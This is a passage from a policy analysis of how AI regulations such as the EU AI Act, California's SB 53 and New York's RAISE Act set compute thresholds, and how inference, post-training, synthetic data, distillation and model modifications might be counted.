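Heim and his co-authors on the Joint Research Centre study conceded more. Erben and colleagues write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They still consider training compute the best available proxy before deployment. They treat inference techniques as a matter for companies further downstream, outside the scope of a threshold for developers, which is an odd description of o1, since OpenAI trained it to reason at length and also runs it for customers. (Authorship of the study didn't imply agreement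 with every claim in it, so these may not be Heim's exact views.)

Erben and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if developers kept the same base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute. Capabilities would then rise while total compute barely moved, and thresholds would become useless for prevention. They see no signs of this, but their evidence is a chart of training compute growing four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The chart shows that developers kept using more compute, but not how much of the improvement in capabilities came from it.

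Some of their other evidence points the other way. They report that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute on post-training and got disproportionately large gains in reasoning, though they warn against generalising from one model. The probable dip in training compute for GPT-5 is also partial evidence that the condition has been met, but Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, so it is too early to say.

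### Caputo on what regulators can see

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025), Caputo argued that the era of scaling pre-training had been convenient for regulators. Large training runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, so only a few companies could attempt them, and officials knew which companies to watch. Scaling laws also made it possible to forecast roughly what each new model could do. If progress came to depend on other methods, more companies might reach the frontier in ways that are harder to track.

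Caputo thought the European threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is vague, and it isn't clear which of these models anyone has to test for systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office has limited staff, and 10^25 FLOP at least gives it a definite cutoff. The Commission's power to designate other models works best when there are only a few leading developers, whose new models it can examine as they appear.

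Erben and colleagues are confident that the Commission can designate capable models that fall below the threshold. The best answer to them is that the Commission has to notice these models first, and cheaper ways to reach the frontier would give it more developers to watch.

Caputo also argued, less convincingly, that the threshold might miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators stretched the phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far". They would need to stretch it only a little to include reinforcement learning, because Recital 111 already covers activities that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. The phrase doesn't fit computation that customers use after release.

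Caputo's argument also depends on pre-training having reached a limit, which he treats as likely but contested. He cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models used some 15 trillion. Training the example model on the whole stock, with a proportional increase in parameters, would multiply its training compute by 400, to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, reaching that level would take about four years. The quantity of text was therefore not yet the obstacle, although good text may well have been scarcer, and Caputo cites reports that the leading companies were already disappointed with their latest large runs. He credits the Act for its mechanisms for updating the rules.

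### Ord's two verdicts

Toby Ord softened his assessment during 2025. In February he wrote that a rapid increase in inference after release would "derail" governance by training thresholds, under the heading "Breaking the strategy". In October he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures, and he changed "Breaking" to "Complicate".

Ord's technical case is nearly the same in both versions, including the example of the 10^24 model and the warning about plateaus. The later version mainly adds an argument that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Ord now points out that models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be those that rely on large amounts of compute. He offers no new measurements to support this, and he could have made the same argument in February.

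The argument is sound but limited. By his February rule of thumb, the example model would need about 27 times as much inference compute to match a rival trained with ten times as much compute. If the rival's owner also increased inference 27-fold, the gap would return. A threshold can therefore still identify the most capable models. But the example model would be as capable as its rival was before the increase, and if that level was dangerous, it doesn't help much that the rival is now even more capable.

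Ord also became more worried about theft. In February he said that high inference costs would make stolen models less valuable, because the thief would still have to pay to run them. In the October version he adds an exception for someone who wants only a few very good answers, such as information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. That person could afford a lot of inference per question, so more models would be good enough for the purpose.

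### Missing models, ranking them and filtering them

Thresholds already missed some dangerous models before o1, and part of the evidence for this doesn't involve inference. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a specialised tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules in less than six hours. The evidence for general-purpose models is less direct, because it consists mostly of test scores. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original training compute. They add that small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across subjects. Ord's exchange rate gives good reason to expect that some capable models will fall below a fixed threshold, but neither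 he nor Ball identifies a model known to be below 10^25 FLOP and shown to be capable of large-scale harm.

Erben and colleagues suggest a check that could help the Commission find such models. The Commission would compare each model's test scores with its declared training compute and investigate any model that scored unusually well for its compute. They intend the check to catch developers who understate their compute, but it would also flag a reasoning model below the threshold.

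Whether training compute still ranks models by capability depends on which models are compared. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are direct evidence against using compute to rank models built by different methods. Ruiloba Portilla's data support a weaker ranking, among models that use the same number of tokens. Erben and colleagues find that compute helps to predict average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task, which is a serious weakness if the danger lies in one ability, such as hacking.

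A compute threshold used as a first filter does not need to rank models correctly. The order of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 matters only if one of them falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A series of leading models below the threshold would be evidence that the filter had failed, but xAI's Grok 4 is evidence against this. Ord estimates that its post-training alone used about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold.

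The threshold can also catch too many models. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. They believe the current threshold already catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Growing training budgets would have caused this problem even without o1. Raising the threshold would reduce the problem, but would also let more models that depend on inference stay below it.

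## Counting inference compute in the threshold

The most direct way to cover models that rely on inference is to count inference compute along with training compute. Researchers have suggested lowering the training threshold for models that use unusually large amounts of inference compute, lowering it for models that can use that much effectively, or combining both kinds of compute in one index. These proposals are all sketches, and each omits at least one number a developer would need to tell whether the rule applied.

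### A threshold that falls as inference rises

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe heavy inference as a way around the law, alongside fine-tuning, reusing older models and expanding them. They recommend that the United States and the European Union treat a threshold as crossed when a model's extra inference compute is equivalent to the training compute it lacks to reach that threshold. The developer would then have the same duties as if training alone had crossed it.

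They estimate that two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which capabilities level off. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that five to six orders of magnitude more inference saves three to four of training. Their charts cover models that generate many answers and keep the best. On a mathematics test, generating ten times as many answers helped about as much as using five times the training compute, which matches the weight of 0.7 in Ord's rule of thumb. On a coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute did.

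Pistillo and Villalobos name a fixed lower threshold for reused models but not for inference, though their estimates imply one. For a model that gets the full benefit, a saving of two orders of magnitude would lower the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP and the American one from 10^26 to 10^24. For mathematics and coding, the European threshold would fall to between 10^21 and 10^22, and the American one to between 10^22 and 10^23. They warn that the rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, because hundreds of models exceed 10^23 FLOP and even more exceed 10^22. The general version would have the same problem in Europe, because it lowers the threshold there to 10^23.

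The rule also needs a definition of normal inference. Pistillo and Villalobos derive theirs from compute-optimal training, which divides a training budget between parameters and data to get the best performance. The usual ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and needs 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, which they put at around 10^11. In their example, a developer raises the figure to 10^15, and they count this as two extra orders of training compute. The model then stands at 10^26 FLOP, well above the European threshold. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

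The proposal gives 10^11 FLOP as the compute for a request, but that is roughly the compute for a single token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. A regulator who took the proposal's figures literally would find this answer more than three orders of magnitude above normal and would treat an everyday chatbot as a 10^26 FLOP model. The rule can work only if it also specifies the length of a normal answer, which the proposal does not do.

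If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens long, then at Pistillo and Villalobos's general exchange rate the example model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the European threshold with answers of about 1,110 to 1,170 tokens, and the American one with answers of 11,000 to 37,000. A compute-optimal model with the same training budget would have about 270 billion parameters, compared with the example model's 100 billion. If that larger model were the baseline, the example model could write 2.7 times as many tokens before reaching either threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most developers depart from the optimal ratio for engineering or economic reasons, so the choice of baseline would affect most models.

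The proposals also leave open which requests count. Averaging across requests could miss the most worrying cases. Ord expects that someone might first use far more inference than normal, such as 100,000 times as much, on a few important tasks. If one request in a million got that much, average inference would rise by only 10%. A rule based on the largest request would catch this, but then a single customer could push a model over the threshold.

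Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would exploit the loophole, because doing so makes every answer more expensive. But according to Ord, by February 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference, so developers can pass at least some of the cost on to customers.

### A lower tier for reasoning models

Ord suggests a threshold that would cover models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a smaller figure, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their post-training lets them benefit from high inference. This avoids counting inference compute. The developer knows how much pre-training a model had and whether its post-training meets the condition before release, and customers' later use can't change either.

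The example model falls between the two figures. If its developer had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length, the rule would cover it, even if every customer then asked for short answers. Otherwise the rule would not cover it. Of OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b, at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would be inside the lower tier, and gpt-oss-20b, at 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would be outside it.

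Ord does not define "high" inference or say how a regulator would tell that a model benefits from it. A definition based on training methods would go out of date as developers found new ones. A regulator could instead test each model with increasing amounts of inference compute and see how long its scores kept rising, but this would be a capability test, and the compute threshold would only determine which models to test. Ord acknowledges that his rule would be more complex than a single threshold and have "fewer bright lines".

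Someone other than the original developer could also add the reasoning training. If this training takes 1% of pre-training compute, as Ord estimates for the first reasoning models, the example model would need 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That would cost about $63,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, not counting staff and failed experiments. A small company could move the model into the lower tier without the original developer's knowledge, and Ord doesn't say which of them would then have the duties.

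As reasoning training becomes standard, the lower tier becomes a plain 10^24 FLOP threshold for nearly every new model. This may be a reason to prefer the simpler rule. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above 10^24 FLOP and fewer than 20 with one above 10^25, so a regulator could have kept track of the additional organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP goes much further. According to Ruiloba Portilla, developers would have to declare even runs above 10^22. The ban is meant to halt the development of superintelligence, but thresholds that low would also leave a wide margin for gains from inference.

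### One index for both

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose putting training and inference into one formula:

C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

The proposed index combines training compute (C_tr) and inference compute (C_inf), with weights a and b that determine how much each matters. The paper calls the index "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and argues that policymakers who ignore inference may underestimate a model's impact. It does not give values for the weights or a score at which duties would begin. It also does not specify whether C_inf means the compute for one answer or for all of a model's answers.

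Ord's rule of thumb suggests setting a to 1 and b to 0.7. With logarithms to base 10 and C_inf taken as the compute for one answer, the example model scores 34.96 when it writes 1,000 tokens and 36.36 when it writes 100,000. To use these scores, a regulator would have to pick a cutoff. One option is 35.01, the score of a model that has the same number of parameters, writes 1,000 tokens and sits exactly at the European threshold. The example model would be just below this cutoff with short answers and far above it with long ones.

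The paper's theory gives some support for adding logarithms. In a simple case, a model completes a skill with probability r at each step of reasoning, so its chance of success within t steps is 1 − (1 − r)^t. When r is small, this chance depends almost entirely on r multiplied by t, so a model with half the success rate per step can catch up by taking twice as many steps. If r also grows as a fixed power of training compute, each order of magnitude of training compute is equivalent to a fixed number of orders of magnitude of inference compute, which is the assumption behind the index. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues find roughly this pattern in a simulation they matched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

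The pattern does not hold when r is zero, because a model that has not learned a necessary skill will fail however many steps it takes, but the index would still rise with each step. Under the cutoff of 35.01, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^23 FLOP would qualify if it spent about 2.5 million tokens on a question, even if its performance had stopped improving long before. A usable index would need to limit how much inference can add, and this limit would differ by model and task.

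### Models and uses

Ord's main objection to counting inference is that compute thresholds are meant to pick out "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and the amount of inference depends on the use. This objection applies to both the index and the threshold that falls as inference rises. For instance, a shop might run the example model with 1,000-token answers while a research company runs it with 100,000-token answers. Ord's rule would place the same model, with the same parameters, below the European threshold in the shop and above the American one at the research company.

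This is awkward for a law that classifies models. If the research company's use counts, the developer takes on duties because of a choice it did not make, and those duties also apply to the copy in the shop. If each use counts separately, the law has to put duties on customers, and regulators have to find out how customers run their models. Such a law could be sensible, but regulators would need different powers and many more inspectors than they would to oversee a few large training runs.

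The objection is weaker if the law looks at how much inference a model can use productively. Epoch AI's account of reasoning models suggests that training largely determines this amount, so it depends more on the model than on the customer. Ord's lower tier relies on the same idea. But the amount doesn't depend on the model alone, because researchers keep finding ways to use more inference, and customers can build their own software around a model after its release.

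Inference compute is also harder to predict before training ends. Heim and Koessler point out that developers have a strong financial reason to estimate training compute accurately in advance, since training an advanced model often takes tens of thousands of chips. Recital 112 of the AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, states that providers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold, because they have to allocate the compute beforehand. Providers have no similar plan for how much inference compute their customers will use. If the developer of the example model learned after release that customers were asking for very long answers, it would be too late to protect the training run against theft or to evaluate the model before release.

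### Per answer or in total

Compute per answer can affect how good the answer is, whereas total inference compute mostly reflects how much people use the model. The example model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token (2N), so its inference compute equals its training compute after about 4.5 × 10^13 tokens, or 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would reach that total in 45 days without any improvement in the answers.

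A threshold on total inference would therefore catch popular models, including weak ones. It would also miss a person who uses a lot of compute on one dangerous question, because even a 100,000-token answer takes only a tiny fraction of the training compute. If a regulator added total inference to the weighted index with Ord's weights, a tenfold increase in use would raise a model's score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A company that doubled its customers could then appear to have built a more capable model. A regulator may care about the scale of use for other reasons, but the number of users measures it more directly.

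Pistillo and Villalobos choose compute per request for this reason, but a request is not a clear unit either. Someone who wants a better answer can send the same question a thousand times and keep the best reply. An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to complete one task, using tools such as a web browser along the way. A limit on compute per call would miss the total used in both cases. A limit per task would require the provider to know which calls belong together, and customers could make that harder by spreading the calls over several accounts.

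### Inference inside and outside training

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, draw the line at who does the inference. They leave downstream inference out of a threshold for developers, while accepting that it might give smaller models advanced capabilities. They add that a measure combining training with downstream inference could still be useful in some contexts, though they don't say which. (The study gives its authors' opinion, not the Commission's position.)

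Erben and colleagues think the compute should count when a developer uses the same techniques as part of training. Suppose the developer of the example model has it write 5 trillion tokens of practice solutions during reinforcement learning. At 2N FLOP per token, this takes 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to exactly 10^25, so any further training would put the model over the European threshold. If the model instead writes 5 trillion tokens for customers after release, none of that compute counts.

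Counting only the inference done during training is workable for a law about developers, because developers control that inference and finish it before release. But this rule leaves out the compute used for the longer answers that customers pay for afterwards, which was the problem that o1 raised.

### What providers already measure

By 2026, the practical objection that nobody could measure inference was much weaker. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service to see which inference controls were already technically possible. Anthropic and OpenAI report the number of reasoning tokens in each response separately, and Google lets customers choose among four levels of thinking. Companies meter tokens because they bill for them. Ansari rates metering reasoning tokens as deployable now, along with 14 of the 19 other mechanisms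 in the paper.

Ansari surveyed the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none of them imposes a duty tied to inference. The survey is short and omits US state laws, but it covers the two thresholds that prompted most of the debate.

To use a billing record as a legal measure, a regulator would have to convert tokens into FLOP, which requires knowing how many parameters the model uses on each token and having a rule for models of different designs. The regulator would also have to trust the provider. Ansari estimates that hardware able to certify which model produced an answer is two to three years from general use in inference services, and that cryptographic proofs are five to ten years away. A "deployable" rating means only that a major provider already uses the basic technology commercially. Ansari judges the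 mechanisms adequate against users of low or medium ability when the provider cooperates, but none adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

Metering also raises a privacy problem. Token counts reveal much less than the text of conversations, but a regulator asking why one customer needed so much inference would soon want to read the conversations as well.

### Declaring a maximum

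In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Caparelli Piochi proposes three reforms that would regulate inference without changing the training threshold. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for a single call, supported by signed technical specifications and auditable logs. They would run dangerous-capability evaluations at that maximum, since a test at a low budget can miss what the model does at a higher one. Caparelli Piochi notes that small models with extended reasoning can beat models 14 times larger running at standard settings. For high-risk applications, providers would also keep full records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

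A declared maximum partly answers the objection about uses. Developers cannot know how much inference each customer will choose, but they can decide before release how much to offer. If the example model's provider declared a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, the Commission could apply Ord's rule, calculate a training equivalent of about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and consider whether to designate the model. A provider that wanted to avoid this review could offer a lower limit, which would restrict what customers could do in one call.

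The declaration would not cover repeated calls, and Caparelli Piochi stresses that agents widen this gap. The poster suggests that agents' total inference compute can far exceed the model's training compute, but this can only be true over a very large number of tasks. If an agent built on the example model made 300 calls of 100,000 tokens each to complete a task, it would use 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and it would take about 1.5 million such tasks to match the model's training compute. The better reason to evaluate agents is that a sequence of calls with tools may accomplish things that no single call can.

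Caparelli Piochi would put the reforms into technical annexes to the AI Act's code of practice and into the testing procedures of national AI safety institutes. The proposal does not set a budget at which extra duties would begin or say which models the declaration should cover. If the declaration covered only models already in the systemic-risk class, the example model's provider would have nothing to declare. For the reform to catch models below the threshold, some of their providers would have to make declarations too, which brings back the need for a lower training threshold like Ord's.

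The records of reasoning are the least certain of the three reforms. Caparelli Piochi argues that none of them depends on a research breakthrough, but acknowledges that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determined its answer, and that researchers have not solved this problem. Auditors might still find useful evidence in the records, but they could not rely on them to show how the model reached a result.

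The poster's leading example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance with an estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, about a third of the European threshold. This is good evidence that a reasoning model below the threshold can be highly capable, but weaker evidence that inference made up for a lack of training, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model for as long as they like. For such models, Caparelli Piochi would replace the declared limit with a disclosure in the documentation. This would warn regulators about the model's capabilities but could not stop a user from exceeding the stated budget.

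## Counting post-training, synthetic data and modifications as training

A less ambitious proposal keeps the threshold where it is and ignores inference after release, but requires developers to count the compute they used in every stage of making the model. If the developer of the example model uses 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the total rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold.

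If Ord's estimate of about 1% is right, the first reasoning models fell far short of that share, but later developers have used more compute for post-training. If post-training made up about 20% of the example model's total compute, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, the model would reach 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP. Most proposals count reinforcement learning, but they differ on synthetic data, models that help train other models, and modifications by another company.

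### The Commission's counting rules

The AI Act has little on what counts as training compute beyond the short list in Recital 111. The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

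Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that contributes directly to parameter updates. They should therefore count reinforcement learning, although Heim and Koessler advise leaving out post-training.

Providers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples they discard, unless the data are publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. Suppose the example model writes 5 trillion tokens of practice solutions and the developer trains it on only the best tenth. Generating all the solutions takes 10^24 FLOP and training on the selected 500 billion tokens takes 3 × 10^23, which raises the model's total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25. If the developer could leave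 out the discarded solutions, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, below the threshold.

The European Commission lets providers leave out several other kinds of compute:

- evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose the model
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
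- the training of any larger model whose outputs the new model learns from
- repeated calculations that save memory

Public data is exempt because it may be indistinguishable from other material on the internet, but the exemption seems to leave a gap. If the example model's developer published all 5 trillion tokens, the 10^24 FLOP spent generating them would apparently not count, and the total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Few companies would give competitors that much data just to avoid a notification, but one that already planned to publish it would benefit.

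The count also continues after release. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life. If the example model's developer released it at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later made two updates of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each, the second would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and require a notification. A provider might dispute this, since Recital 111 mentions only activities "prior to deployment".

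### Inclusion by default

The Joint Research Centre's compute study was written by outside experts from a pool that also advised the Commission on the guidelines. Erben and colleagues call their approach "inclusionary-by-default". They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The name slightly overstates the approach's breadth, because this test excludes most synthetic data.

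The second condition matters a great deal for a system like AlphaGo Zero. According to the study, searching for each move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the games were useful for training only at the program's current level of skill. A wider count can include even very large amounts of inference used during training.

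Erben and colleagues treat a stored dataset differently from data generated during training. If the example model learns from its own latest attempts, the compute for generating its practice solutions counts, and the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer generates the same solutions beforehand as a reusable dataset, only the compute for training on them counts, and the total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues argue that such data can be used for many models, that auditors would struggle to tell which model generated it, and that a company shouldn't be worse off for generating data itself than for buying it. These are reasonable practical objections, but Recital 111 explicitly includes synthetic data generation, as they acknowledge, so the Commission had little room to follow their advice.

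Erben and colleagues would also exempt operations from detailed tracking if together they took less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. They chose 20% because it is slightly more than the error that remains after averaging two estimates of a model's compute. The exemption matters little for a model far from the threshold, but it could keep the example model below it. Reinforcement learning that uses 20% as much compute as pre-training is only 16.7% of the total, so the developer might leave it out and report 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

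### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a student model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can be cheap to train because much of the expensive learning took place when the teacher was trained. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training R1, the model it was partly distilled from.

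Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system, including the compute used to train a teacher model. If the example model had learned from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would be at least 5.9 × 10^25. Under the Commission's guidelines, the example model's own 9 × 10^24 would increase only by the compute the teacher used to write private training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's earlier draft had counted the teacher's training. They consider accounting standards with a loophole for teacher training potentially "highly limited in their effectiveness".

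The guidelines give no reason for excluding teachers, but Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's training compute contributed to the student's abilities. The preference dataset Ultrafeedback, for example, used answers from 17 models, many from companies that had not disclosed their compute. Adding a teacher's compute to each student's could also give absurd results. A developer that used one large teacher to train ten small students would have ten models above the threshold, however weak the students were. But ignoring the teacher's compute lets a company train a large model, keep it off the market and sell a student that is nearly as good.

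New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, avoids this arithmetic. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. A model distilled from such a model also counts if its own compute cost exceeds $5 million. The bill defines distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, so a much weaker student would not qualify. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the example model cost about $6.3 million to pre-train. It could therefore be a frontier model in New York if it had learned from one, even though its own compute is far below the main threshold. (The bill's duties would still apply only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models.)

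Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a similar rule for distillation and other ways of reusing models, under which a student model would take on its teacher's legal status. As an alternative, they suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. Tenfold is near the top of the savings they report. In one comparison they chart, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute for the same performance, which is only a 2.5-fold saving. The rule based on the teacher's status seems better because it doesn't depend on a single estimate of savings for very different techniques.

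The main counting proposals differ as follows:

| Does this compute count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, with a possible exemption for small amounts | Yes |
| Generating private, reusable data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training a separate, finished teacher | No | No | Yes, unless it is an open model |
| Abandoned training branches | No, if only the staff's knowledge carries over | No | Yes |
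| Safety training | Yes, if it updates parameters | Yes | No, if it only reduces risk |

Casper and colleagues exempt open models because anyone can already use them, and because records of how they were made are often poor. To stop developers from exploiting this exemption, they suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before the new project began. They also exempt safety work to avoid discouraging it. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are often hard to separate. Casper and colleagues accept that the line is unclear and would require an auditable justification for each exemption.

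### When another company changes the model

The European Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, a company that exceeds the one-third threshold also takes on the duties for that class. The Commission expects few modifications to be that large at present.

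For the example model, a third of the original training compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it stays below that threshold and normally doesn't become a provider. The modified model's training now totals 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, yet neither company would normally have to notify the Commission. The original developer would have had to notify it after doing the same work. This is a serious weakness for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can change a model's abilities a lot with much less than a third of its original compute. The Commission could still designate the modified model, or find that the change was significant despite the low figure.

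A modifier that neither knows the original model's compute nor can estimate it uses a fallback threshold. For a model in the systemic-risk class, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For other models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the figure above which the Commission generally considers a model that produces language, images or video to be general-purpose. For the example model, the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 90 times lower than the normal threshold, and reinforcement learning that used just 1% of the pre-training compute would exceed it. A modifier could avoid the fallback if the original developer published the number of parameters and training tokens, which would make the compute easy to estimate.

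California's SB 53, the law that followed the vetoed SB 1047, has no one-third rule. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. This settles whether fine-tuning counts, which the US executive order had left open. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and it sets no minimum size for a material modification, so it could be read to cover a company that makes a fairly small change to someone else's 10^26 model. The example model would remain far below the threshold with or without its reinforcement learning.

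Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a smaller fraction for the American order, counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. Their figure comes from a scaling law for pre-training, which implies that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, enough to distinguish a real improvement from noise. But reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't work like a bit more pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

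Pistillo and Villalobos also propose a lower threshold for model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. Studies found that this technique used 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. They would therefore lower the European threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The example model would exceed either figure if its developer had built it this way. Such rules require regulators to know how each model was made, and a new technique might need another threshold.

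### How precise the count can be

The European Commission describes the same two methods for estimating training compute as Erben and colleagues, one based on the model's architecture, such as the formula 6ND, and one based on hardware use. The hardware estimate is sensitive to the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. For instance, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would take 26 days to train the example model if they ran at 40% of that speed. If the true share were 45%, training for those 26 days would have used 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

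Providers may use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. If the reported figure is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so a provider could honestly report that the example model was below the threshold when it was above it.

Erben and colleagues would require both estimates. They cite earlier work which found that the two usually agree but can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. If the architecture gave 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model, the hardware records might give 1.8 × 10^25, and at most one of these figures could be within 30% of the truth. Reporting both would reveal the discrepancy, which might stay hidden if the provider reported only the lower figure. The model would be over the threshold under either the geometric mean used in the study's main text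 (1.27 × 10^25) or the harmonic mean used in its annex (1.2 × 10^25).

Excluding some activities from the training-compute count makes the count harder to check. Hardware records cover all the computation on a set of chips, but they don't separate training the model from training a reward model that the provider may leave out. They also omit work done on another company's chips. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware records because they are simple and reveal less about a model's design, and they warn against excluding particular techniques for this reason. Casper and colleagues would instead require an itemised report with a calculation for each activity and a justification for each exemption. Regulators could audit that report, but it would require more paperwork and disclose more sensitive information.

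### What a wider count leaves out

Even a careful count of training compute excludes the inference customers use after release. The example model would therefore stay below the European threshold if its reinforcement learning used only 1% as much compute as its pre-training, even if the reinforcement learning let it make good use of long answers.

Some post-training uses even less compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, a technique called direct preference optimisation. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. They report that the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. They suggest regulators could ask developers to report such techniques when the new abilities are dangerous. Such reports might be useful, but adding 5 × 10^20 FLOP to the example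 model's total would not change its second significant figure.

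## Benchmark scores and dangerous-capability tests as triggers

A capability trigger relies on testing the finished model, whereas a regulator using training compute has to infer what the model can do, even if the compute count is complete. The tests could be general benchmarks, which measure broad ability in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, or dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help with harmful acts such as cyberattacks. Either kind could catch a model like o1 without a formula for converting inference compute into training compute, because better answers raise the score whether they come from more training or more inference.

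### A score built from general benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out a detailed benchmark trigger. The trigger compares models with each other rather than trying to measure danger, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

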